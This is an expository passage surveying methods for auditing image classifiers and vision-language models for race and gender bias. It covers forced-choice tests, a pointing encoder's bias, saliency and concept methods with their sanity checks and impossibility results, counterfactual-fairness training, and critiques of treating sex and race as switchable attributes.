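In the forced-choice test, the researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked them to choose which person earned more, was better educated or would be safer to approach. They asked each question twice, swapping the pictures' positions, and kept only consistent answers. This excluded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The models tended to choose the male version for income and the female version for safety. In the income test, they often rejected Black women regardless of who was in the other picture, and often chose White men.

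The researchers measured how far the choices between each pair of groups departed from an even split. For income, the average departure was 38 to 43 percentage points, out of a possible 50, in the four models they report. With Gemini, this means that choices between a typical pair of groups split about 93 to 7. For safety, the departures were 18 to 29 points.

The paper's general formula for win rates counts a win for a group even when both faces in the pair belong to that group. With these ten versions, a model with no preference would therefore give both men and women a win rate of 64%. The published gender results avoid this problem by comparing men and women of the same race, so 50% means no preference.

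In the second format, the model saw one picture and chose a salary bracket or level of education. All four models with usable answers gave men higher salary brackets than women. GPT-5 tended to choose the male version as better educated when it compared two pictures, but gave women higher levels of education when it judged each picture separately. An auditor who used only one format would have missed this reversal.

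In the third format, the models recommended a salary in dollars based on a portrait and a short biography. Each of 50 biographies per occupation appeared with every face, for 24,000 cases in all. Changing the face alone could change the recommended salary. The differences were largest for chief executives, for whom some models recommended much less when the face was not White. In other occupations, the racial differences were smaller or reversed.

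Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from the answers for everyone. For salary, the differences were larger on the ordinary photographs for every group, as one would expect if clothing and background add to the effect of the face. For education, however, the difference for Black people was about twice as large on the edited FOCUS images (4.9 against 2.5 on the paper's scale), so ordinary photographs may have masked a difference here too.

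The edited faces showed the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images, but the researchers warn that the edits may also have changed apparent age or expression. They describe their results as disparities under one editing method, not as the effect of race or gender alone. All 480 images come from 48 photographs, which limits how far the results apply to other scenes.

### Models that point at people

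In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (October 2026), Azizi, Razmara and colleagues audited SteerViT, a text-steerable visual encoder. This newer kind of system takes a picture and a phrase such as "the red car" and returns a heatmap of where the described thing is. The researchers arranged four people in a square, moved each person through all four positions, and recorded who received the largest share of the heatmap. The shares always add up to 100%, so the model has to point somewhere even if the phrase describes nobody. The test is therefore a forced choice among four people, although the heatmap also measures the size of each preference.

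When the square contained two women and two men, the model selected a woman for "the person" only 15% of the time. When it contained four women of different races, the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time, compared with 38% for "the person" and 25% for random choice. The model selected the Black person about 9 percentage points more often when given words for criminals than when given words for occupations, though the uncertainty is large (1 to 17 points).

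The result for "the man" resembles the errors in Gender Shades, but an accuracy test would not have revealed it, because the model correctly identified the gender of single faces 94% to 99% of the time in every racial group. Azizi and colleagues found that the preference for the Black woman remained after they adjusted for hair length, background brightness and CLIP's rating of how masculine each face looked.

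In real photographs of several people, the effects were in the same direction as in the synthetic squares but smaller, so the squares exaggerate how much the preference matters in ordinary scenes. In photographs containing women and men, 49% of the people were women, but a woman was selected for "the person" only 24.5% of the time. In 100 photographs of women only, a Black woman was selected for "the man" 61% of the time, compared with 42% for random choice. The difference between crime words and occupation words shrank to 2.6 points.

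The effects come mainly from the part of SteerViT that connects the phrase to the picture. With that part switched off, the heatmap favoured neither men nor Black women. Four other models that locate things from a description showed no link between crime words and Black people, and much weaker racial preferences for "the man", so the bias is not a general property of such models. SteerViT was also retrained so that it could return no location and would spread its heatmap evenly when a phrase gave no reason to prefer anyone. This reduced the share for the Black woman under "the man" from 75.6% to 29.4%.

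### Subgroups defined by several attributes

Comparing one attribute at a time can miss a problem that affects only certain combinations of attributes. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 18% of women with glasses and 18% of men without glasses, but only 2% of women without glasses and 2% of men with glasses. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, for men, for people with glasses and for people without them.

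Gender Shades combined two demographic attributes. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, searches for hidden subgroups defined by demographic attributes together with the visual context of the picture. After an attempt to correct the classifier, the method retests the same subgroups to measure whether the worst-affected ones have improved and whether new disparities have appeared.

Searching through many combinations of attributes carries the same risk of chance findings as searching through many style coordinates. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, so 10,240 photographs spread evenly would leave ten in each. If the classifier's true error rate is 5% in every subgroup, about 88 subgroups will still show an error rate of at least 20% by chance. Those error rates would probably fall on new photographs even if the classifier stayed the same. To find out whether a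 correction worked, an auditor should therefore run both the old and the new classifier on photographs that weren't used to choose the subgroups.

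## How attribute tests relate to saliency maps and concept methods

An attribute test measures how much a named change, such as adding a beard, moves a classifier's score. Attribution methods produce *saliency maps*, which show how important each pixel was to the output, usually as a heatmap over the picture. In 2019, Denton and colleagues described these maps as the most common way to explain a neural network. Concept methods measure the influence of a named characteristic, as attribute tests do, but some do this by locating the characteristic inside the network instead of changing the picture.

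### What attribution methods compute

The simplest attribution method is *gradient saliency*. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines the map as the gradients ∂*u*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *u* is the logit for a label and *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i*. Each gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a tiny change in one pixel.

Larger changes can have effects that differ from what the gradient suggests. Suppose a smile classifier gives a face a score of 0.99, and closing the mouth lowers the logit by 5 and the score to 0.40. Extrapolating from the gradient of the score would give a fall of only 0.05, because the sigmoid is almost flat at 0.99. Using the logit avoids this error, but the network's inner layers can flatten out too.

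*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x̄*, often an all-black picture, to the image *x*. The value for pixel *i* is

$$IG_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The values for all the pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* uses the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer, which form coarse grids that correspond to areas of the picture. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse and shows only the areas that count in favour of the label.

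Other methods hide parts of the picture. *Occlusion* covers one region at a time and records the change in score. *LIME* divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. It uses each patch's coefficient as the measure of its importance. *SHAP*, when applied to image regions, gives each region its Shapley value, which is the average change in score when that region is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the regions.

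Occlusion and SHAP can disagree about how important a feature is. If a classifier detects a face whenever at least one eye is visible, covering either eye alone doesn't change its output, so occlusion gives both eyes a value of zero. SHAP gives each eye half the credit.

Saliency methods assign values to locations in an image, whereas an attribute test assigns a value to an attribute. One attribute, such as skin tone, can cover many locations, and two attributes, such as lipstick and a smile, can share the same location.

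### From pixel gradients to attribute effects

The two kinds of result are mathematically connected. Let *x*(λ) be the picture after an edit of strength λ. By the chain rule, the score changes along the edit at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\lambda} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\lambda}.$$

Each product is the pixel gradient times the rate at which the edit changes that pixel. A saliency map contains only the gradient.

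Take a classifier with two pixels and the linear score *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 2 for the second. An edit that raises the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.1 changes the score by

$$1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.$$

The saliency map ranks the second pixel higher, but the first pixel contributes more to this edit's effect because the edit changes it more.

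Suppose both pixels belong to the mouth and this edit adds lipstick. Another edit parts the lips, which raises the first pixel by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.1, so its effect is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The classifier responds to the lipstick but not to the parted lips. However, the original face has only one saliency map, which highlights the mouth. The map cannot show whether lipstick, shape or colour mattered, because these involve different changes to the same pixels.

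An auditor with both edits and the signed gradient for every colour channel could calculate the two effects. But researchers often discard some of this information. For example, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and averages them over the colour channels to measure importance in general. With absolute values, the two pixels' contributions to the effect of parting the lips would add up to 0.4 instead of cancelling. Averaging over the channels removes information needed to distinguish red lips from pale ones.

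For a full-strength edit, the gradient may change along the way. Integrated gradients can take this into account if the auditor uses the original image *x* as the baseline and the edited image *x′* as the endpoint:

$$\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \alpha(x' - x)\big)\,d\alpha = f(x') - f(x).$$

By the chain rule, the score's rate of change at each point on the straight path from *x* to *x′* is the sum of the pixel gradients, each multiplied by *x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ. Adding up this rate along the path gives the total change in score. The auditor could get the total by running the classifier twice, but integrated gradients also divides it among the pixels. If a large share of a beard's effect comes from background pixels, the editor has probably changed something it should not have.

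This division depends on the path. Halfway along the straight path, the picture is a blend of the two images with a half-transparent beard, and the classifier may respond oddly to it. An image generator's path, on which the beard grows in gradually, would give the same total but could divide it differently.

Goldwasser and Hooker use the chain rule in their search for images that change a classifier's answer. They carry the pixel gradient back through the generator *G* to find how the score depends on the latent code **z**. The dot product of this gradient with an attribute vector **d**,

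$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}} f(G(\mathbf{z})) \cdot \mathbf{d},$$

is the rate at which the score changes along that attribute. An auditor could therefore estimate the effect of a slight edit to every attribute that has a vector from a single gradient calculation. Larger edits would still require edited images.

### Concept activation vectors and causal concept effects

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, takes a similar derivative inside the classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method, which has four steps:

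1. Collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the activations, which are the outputs of one of its layers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The normal to its boundary is the *concept activation vector*, **v**.
4. For each image of the class being explained, calculate how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move along **v**. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the logit rises.

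Denton and colleagues found their attribute vectors much as TCAV finds its concept vectors, but in a generator's latent space, so they could turn each movement along a vector into a picture. TCAV doesn't need pictures of the change, so it can test concepts that no image editor can render, but nobody can look at the change to check that it is the intended one.

By the chain rule, the effect of a small edit on a logit depends on how the edit changes the activations. TCAV uses **v** in place of that change, which can mislead. Suppose a layer has one number for blond hair and another for femininity, and the logit for "woman" depends only on the second, with gradient (0, 1). If most of the blond examples are women, **v** might be (0.8, 0.6). The derivative along **v** is then 0.6 for every image, which gives blond hair the maximum TCAV score of 1. But an edit that changed only the hair would move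 the activations along (1, 0) and leave the logit unchanged.

Goyal and colleagues propose the *causal concept effect* to avoid this error. It compares average scores when someone sets the concept *C* to be present or absent:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The word "do" marks an intervention, so the comparison is controlled. If the edited pairs are perfect, the causal concept effect equals the score sensitivity for adding the attribute.

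The researchers trained gender classifiers on subsets of CelebA that varied in how strongly blond hair was associated with women. They then measured the effect of blond hair in four ways. They changed the hair colour in test photographs with StarGAN, an existing image editor, and trained their own generator to produce pairs of faces from the same latent code, one with blond hair and one without. They also made an observational comparison of existing photographs and applied TCAV.

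| Women and men with blond hair in training | StarGAN edits | Generated pairs | Observational comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The observational comparison gives a larger effect than either kind of edited image in every row. The TCAV scores can't be compared directly with these effects, because they measure how often the logit would rise, not by how much. The TCAV score barely changes from the second row to the third, although the effect measured with StarGAN more than doubles.

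StarGAN is an imperfect reference, since it may have changed other features too. Goyal and colleagues therefore ran another test, where they knew the true effect because they had pasted an object into pictures of rooms. They trained a classifier to tell bathrooms from showers, with the object in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The true effect was 0.69, and the estimate from generated pairs was 0.65.

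But the estimate was only 0.35 when the researchers encoded an existing picture and then edited it. This method also gave too low an estimate for their coloured bars, 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall. The code may still have carried some information about the original object or colour, which would have weakened the edit. An audit that edits photographs through an encoder may therefore underestimate an attribute's effect.

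The methods also differ in the access they require.

| Method | Access to the classifier | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM | Internals | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | A baseline image |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP over regions | Scores only | A division into regions and something to put in place of hidden ones |
| TCAV | Internals | Example images with and without the concept |
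| Causal concept effect, attribute edits | Scores only | An image editor or generator |

An outside auditor of a commercial service can use only methods that need nothing more than prediction scores. For developers, who can also access the model's internals, Denton and colleagues suggest using TCAV to find possible biases and edited images to test them.

### Linking regions to named attributes

Some methods try to connect the region a heatmap highlights with a characteristic people can name. In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) describe a gender classifier that had learned to rely on lipstick. Grad-CAM maps of six random faces highlighted the mouth inconsistently, so someone looking at a few maps could have missed the problem.

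FaceX summarises Grad-CAM maps over a collection of photographs. It divides each face into 19 regions and accessories, such as the upper lip, hair and earrings. It averages the map's values within each region, then across all the faces that have that region. For the lipstick classifier, the lips had the highest averages.

This average shows only which regions the classifier relies on. To suggest which characteristic matters there, FaceX also displays the small patches of photographs with the highest values in each region. If many patches show painted lips, the classifier may be relying on lipstick, but it may also be relying on the lips' shape or expression. Telling these apart requires a test, such as adding lipstick to faces and measuring the change in score.

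Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 gender and age classifiers on photographs in which one attribute, such as smiling or a necklace, matched the label 99% of the time. FaceX gave the region for that attribute an average rank of 2.25 and never ranked it below sixth. The two lowest ranks were for gender classifiers trained with eyeglasses (sixth) and earrings (fifth). FaceX may have missed these shortcuts, or the classifiers may have relied on something else. The researchers suspect that the classifier trained with earrings had learned lipstick instead, because the two often go together. Editing each attribute separately could settle the question.

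The lips' top ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. They ranked first even for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without added bias, probably because lipstick and gender are already strongly correlated there. For a classifier trained on FairFace, a more balanced collection, they ranked 13th. The ranking therefore reflects differences between classifiers, but an auditor needs a comparison like this to interpret it.

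*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes CAVLI, which combines TCAV with LIME. To check whether a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, CAVLI finds the patches most closely associated with "grassland" and those that most affect the score for "cow", then measures how much they overlap. This method suits concepts that occupy different parts of a picture. It would be less useful for separating lipstick from a smile, because both would overlap with the same patches.

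*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of occlusion that starts from the name of an attribute. For "smiling", the method uses SigLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to find the 50 pictures that fit the description best. It then covers the patches that match most closely, about 7% of each picture, and records how much the score changes. It chooses among seven ways of covering the patches, such as blurring them or filling them with black. The method needs only scores, and it also works on models that write captions. Ties in a picture pushed captions towards male words in nine out of ten such models, and cakes pushed them towards female words in seven.

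On three classifiers trained on CelebA, the method's ranking of attributes correlated with a reference ranking at 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. However, the reference ranking also came from hiding regions, which favours a method that does the same. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a further experiment to address it. A more basic limitation is that the method cannot separate the smile, the lipstick and the shape of the lips, because covering the mouth hides all three. It also cannot test lighting, because there is no region to cover.

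The ranking formula can also place a small, consistent effect above a much larger but more variable one, because the researchers divide each attribute's average effect by its standard deviation to penalise noisy results. For example, an attribute that raises the score by 0.40 on half of the pictures and has no effect on the rest has an average and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a value of 1. An attribute that raises the score by 0.01 on half of the pictures and by 0.03 on the rest gets a value of 2, so it ranks higher even though its average effect is only a tenth as large.

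### Testing whether maps reflect the classifier

An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, yet its output would look as convincing as a saliency map that highlights the bird in a picture labelled "bird". Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the classifier does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They used a large network for photographs of objects and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing.

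Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Combining it with Grad-CAM gave the same result.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the maps were compared with their signs or by absolute value. With signs, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. By absolute value, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values when the baseline is black, so the image remains visible in the map.

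In another check, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of each digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

A method that fails these checks may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. If a picture has only one object to highlight, even maps for very different networks may look alike.

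Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution methods reveal a shortcut. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and trained networks on three versions of them. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the label. In the second, half of each group had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on photographs with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

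The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, and measured how much importance each map assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that importance, while at most 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been a clue in training. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without any watermarked photographs, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

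Some of this highlighting may be legitimate. Clark and colleagues point out that a network that learns to ignore a watermark may have to use the watermarked pixels to work out what lies underneath. The networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half of the test photographs had them, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90. But if a method highlights the watermark in all these cases, an auditor can't use it to tell which network has learned the shortcut. The study did not test occlusion, LIME or Grad-CAM, so its results may not apply to them.

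With edited pairs, an auditor would add the watermark to photographs and measure whether the score for "dog" rises. The average change should be clearly positive for networks that use the watermark as a clue and close to zero for those that have learned to ignore it. Searching for edits that change a classifier's answer can also reveal such a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a face edited to change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". The edit left the mouth the same but made a watermark more opaque.

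### What the impossibility results rule out

Better saliency maps would not remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have on its own.

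An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing an auditor how a small change to the input would affect the score. For example, a classifier whose only input is one pixel might give a score of 0.5 both when the pixel is black, which is the baseline, and at the pixel's actual brightness. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

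The researchers prove a general version of this for any class of classifiers that is flexible enough, including ordinary neural networks. Suppose that someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a classifier responds to small changes in a feature. In the worst case,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a real response, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting no response. A rule that detects 90% of real responses would therefore raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some classifier, which is no better than guessing without looking at the attribution.

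Networks trained on real data might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On three image datasets, they changed individual pixels slightly and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and gradient-based methods all performed close to random guessing. This is a demanding test because a single pixel rarely matters much in a photograph, and it doesn't show that attributions for whole regions, such as the mouth, are equally uninformative.

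The theorem applies when the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor cares about, as a black image usually does. It does not conflict with using integrated gradients between the original and edited images, because the attributions then sum to exactly the edit's effect on the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what to find out, then running the classifier on many changed inputs. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether small changes to ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such responses with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. An attribute test needs far fewer runs because it examines one change, but it provides no information about other changes to the same pixels.

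*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof, which also applies to attribute tests, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that every pair of features is put in order. For example, if lipstick and heavy makeup nearly always appear together in the training photographs, training could produce one classifier that relies more on lipstick and another, equally accurate, that relies more on makeup. A ranking that puts the two attributes in order cannot stay the same for both classifiers and be faithful to each. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two attributes unranked.

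An auditor of one classifier can instead report what that classifier does, but the ranking may no longer hold after the developer retrains it on the same photographs, even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Failures that attribute tests share

Attribute tests avoid the failure that Clark and colleagues found, because a striking feature gets a high value only if editing it changes the score. They also show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and they can separate characteristics that occupy the same pixels. But these advantages depend on the editor, because entanglement can make an attribute test give a wrong result, as it did for TCAV with blond hair in the invented example.

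Edits and occlusion can both produce pictures unlike anything in the training data. A black square over the mouth may lower the score for "smiling" either because it hides the smile or because the classifier wasn't trained on faces with black squares. Similarly, a badly drawn beard may change a score because it is a beard or because it is badly drawn. The results of both methods also depend on what replaces the original feature, such as the fill used for a hidden region or the new hair colour in an edit.

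The checks by Adebayo and colleagues would reveal little about these problems, because they change the classifier, not the generator that edits the images. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The first changes the characteristic that the label describes, which should have a large effect. With coloured digits, changing the digit had an average effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second adds a meaningless yes-or-no tag to the generator's training data and measures the effect of switching it, which was only 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are seriously wrong, but a generator that always widens the smile when it adds lipstick could pass both.

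## When a change in score is evidence of unfairness

Adding a beard to the invented face lowered its score for "smiling" from 0.62 to 0.48. To conclude from this that the classifier is unfair, an auditor also has to assume that:

- the edit changed nothing except the beard;
- a beard has no bearing on whether someone is smiling;
- the correct label is the same for both images;
- the lower score puts people with beards at a disadvantage.

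Entanglement is therefore only one way the inference can fail. Denton and colleagues are careful to call a systematic effect of facial hair a "potentially undesirable bias", reasoning that facial hair should be irrelevant to smiling if all else is equal.

### Relevant attributes and correct labels

Whether an attribute is relevant depends on the task. Changing the shape of the mouth should change the score for "smiling", and grey hair should raise an estimate of someone's age. A beard is a harder case because it can hide part of the mouth. If a beard affected the score only in this way, it would make the classifier less certain about both smiling and unsmiling faces. It might lower the score of a smiling face from 0.90 to 0.75 and raise that of an unsmiling face from 0.10 to 0.20. If the classifier instead associates beards with not smiling, both scores will fall.

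The errors that Denton and colleagues found on real photographs look more like a general fall in scores, since their classifier missed more smiles on bearded faces but reported fewer smiles where there were none. CelebA's beard labels are too unreliable to confirm this, so an auditor would do better to add beards to images of smiling and unsmiling faces and compare the two effects. Even if scores fall only because the beard hides the mouth, bearded people will still wait longer for a camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

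An edit can also change the correct label. Making a blond person bald removes the blond hair, so the prediction of a "blond hair" classifier should change. For a label such as "attractive", the auditor can only find the correct answer for the edited image by asking people to rate it, and their ratings may contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

The label also determines whether a lower score is a disadvantage. A fall in the score for "aggressive" would usually benefit the person in the picture.

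An unchanged score also doesn't show that the classifier treats someone well. If a smiling woman scores 0.20 for "smiling" both before and after an edit, the flip rate is zero but both labels are wrong. An auditor can catch this by reporting the error rate on both versions. A classifier that makes far more mistakes on one group, but whose labels stay the same under the edit, is harder to catch because the edit may not have changed what causes the mistakes.

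### Why stable labels can hide a gap between groups

Jung and colleagues found such classifiers when they compared training methods on two tasks, detecting blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The table gives their results. "Flips" is the percentage of edited pairs whose label changed when the editor changed the person's visible sex characteristics. "Gap" is the largest difference between the sexes in equalised odds, in percentage points, on the original photographs.

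| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flips | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flips | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited images added to the training data | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Penalty for treating a pair differently | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| MFD, designed to reduce the gap | 94.37 | 4.61 | 19.00 | 90.47 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
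| CKD, the researchers' remedy | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

Blond men are rare in CelebA, so that gap was probably measured on few photographs. This makes it less certain that the penalty widened the gap than that it failed to shrink it. An auditor who had only the edited pairs would have chosen the classifier with the largest gap in the table.

The researchers explain this with a theorem. They divide what is visible in a photograph into parts. One part, *X*_Y, depends on the true label, such as the colour of the hair. Another, *X*_A, depends on the sensitive attribute *A*, and includes the beard and jawline. A third, *X*_G, depends on some further attribute *G*, such as hair length, which is correlated with *A* but not caused by it. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

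$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=y)\, \max_{X_G,\,X_G'} d(X_G, X_G'),$$

where

$$d(X_G, X_G') = \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\big|.$$

The left side is the gap between the groups among people with the same true label. The right side measures how far the prediction can move when only the part of the picture governed by *G* changes.

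Because the classifier is counterfactually fair, its prediction does not depend on the beard or jawline, only on *X*_Y and *X*_G. Among people with the same true label, *X*_Y is distributed identically in both groups, so only *X*_G can make the groups' predictions differ. If we match each person in one group with someone in the other who has the same *X*_Y, their predictions can differ by at most the largest value of *d*. Averaging over all the matches proves the inequality.

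Suppose a classifier ignores beards and jawlines, but recognises blond hair 90% of the time when it is long and 50% of the time when it is short. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it will recognise 82% of the blond women (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%) and 54% of the blond men, a gap of 28 points. Yet changing the women into men with the same hair would not change any labels. The theorem's upper bound on the gap here is 40 points, reached if all the women have long hair and all the men have short hair.

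The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap in error rates. A classifier that ignores *G* must have equal error rates, but one that relies on *G* may or may not have a large gap. The theorem also does not identify *G*, so the evidence that it is hair length comes from experiments. Editing hair length in the CelebA photographs changed the most labels for the classifier trained with the penalty, which also had the largest gap, and the fewest (10.85%) for the one trained with the researchers' remedy.

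The researchers also tested the explanation on data they could control. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, into two classes and added grainy noise to some pictures as the "sensitive attribute". A change in contrast stood in for hair length. As they made the noise and the contrast change coincide more often, the classifier trained with the penalty remained stable when the noise changed, but its gap grew. When the two matched 80% of the time, its gap was 33.23 points, compared with 27.46 for ordinary training. This is stronger evidence than the CelebA result because the researchers set the correlation themselves.

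### Training against the hidden attribute

The remedy, *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CKD), uses an already trained classifier as a "teacher". For each pair, the researchers take the teacher's internal representations of the original image and the edited one and average them. They then train a new classifier, the "student", to produce that average for both images. With *f* for the student's representation and *f*ᵀ for the teacher's, the added penalty is

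$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert f(x_i) - m_i\rVert^2 + \lVert f(x_i') - m_i\rVert^2\Big), \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f^{T}(x_i) + f^{T}(x_i')\big).$$

The average removes much of the difference between the two images, so the student learns to treat them alike. The student also copies the teacher's other behavior, including its low reliance on hair length. The full training objective combines this term with the usual penalty for wrong predictions and the earlier penalty on pairs.

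The teacher is a classifier with ordinary training. Although it is biased, Jung and colleagues presume that it relies mainly on sex characteristics, which are an easy shortcut, and so has less need of hair length. A classifier that is barred from using sex characteristics relies on hair length instead. On the CIFAR-10 images, the student's gap was smaller when the teacher was better at ignoring contrast. The gap was 12.65 points with a teacher trained on the pair penalty, 7.30 with an ordinary teacher, and 4.01 with a teacher trained on pictures in which noise and contrast were unrelated.

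CKD narrowed the gap on CelebA, but errors rose from about 4.5% to 6.9% of all photographs, and the remaining gap of 13 points is still large. On LFW, CKD's gap of 1.88 is practically the same as the 1.90 from combining MFD with the pair penalty, although that combination left about twice as many flips.

Jung and colleagues also conclude that methods designed to shrink the gap between groups do little to reduce flips. Their LFW results support this, but on CelebA one such method, MFD, more than halved the flips without using any edited pairs.

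Earlier studies of tabular data found that counterfactually fair classifiers also treated groups equally. Jung and colleagues suggest that photographs differ because "sex" means something different in them. In a table of personal records, no other variable causes a person's sex, so anything correlated with sex is likely to be its effect and would change with it in a counterfactual. In their photographs, "sex" means visible characteristics such as a beard, and a beard does not cause short hair.

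That is true of beards, but it is much less clear for hair length, because how other people understand and respond to a person's sex may influence how long that person's hair is.

### Whether sex and race can be switched

Jung and colleagues chose the features by which their annotators judged the edits. They compiled 20 candidates with the help of GPT-4o, a language model, selected nine with guidance from fairness experts, and then added makeup. If they had also added hair length, their edits would have exposed classifiers that relied on it, and the flip rate after training with the penalty might have been far above 2.53%. The classifier's measured fairness therefore depends on which features the researchers counted as part of sex.

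In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that no such boundary can separate sex from its supposed effects. They examine *modularity*, the assumption in causal models that one can intervene on one part of a system while the other mechanisms keep working as before. A modular model of sex needs a feature, sex by itself, that causes things like hairstyle and occupation without including them. In their view, many of these things are part of what sex is as a social status. Changing a person's sex while holding those things fixed would then be like changing whether a banknote is money while holding fixed whether shops accept it.

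Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, had already made a related argument about race. An experimenter can vary race between otherwise identical people only by reducing it to visible signs, such as skin colour. But if race is a social category, those signs matter because of how a society has treated the people who have them. Darkening the skin in an image and leaving everything else unchanged therefore alters a sign of race without most of the social context that gives it meaning.

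In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart set out principles for stating the assumptions that a counterfactual usually leaves implicit. The principles apply whichever theory of counterfactuals a researcher prefers. An auditor following them would have to say what "sex" refers to in the edited pair and why hair length stayed the same.

These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. Suppose that darkening the skin in an image lowers a classifier's score for "trustworthy". The classifier is then responding to a feature people use to assign one another to races, which is cause for concern whether or not the edit changed anybody's race. Field experiments that send employers identical applications under different names rely on similar reasoning. A finding of no effect is more vulnerable because it shows only that the classifier ignores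 skin colour. The classifier might still treat racial groups differently because of hairstyles, clothing or other features.

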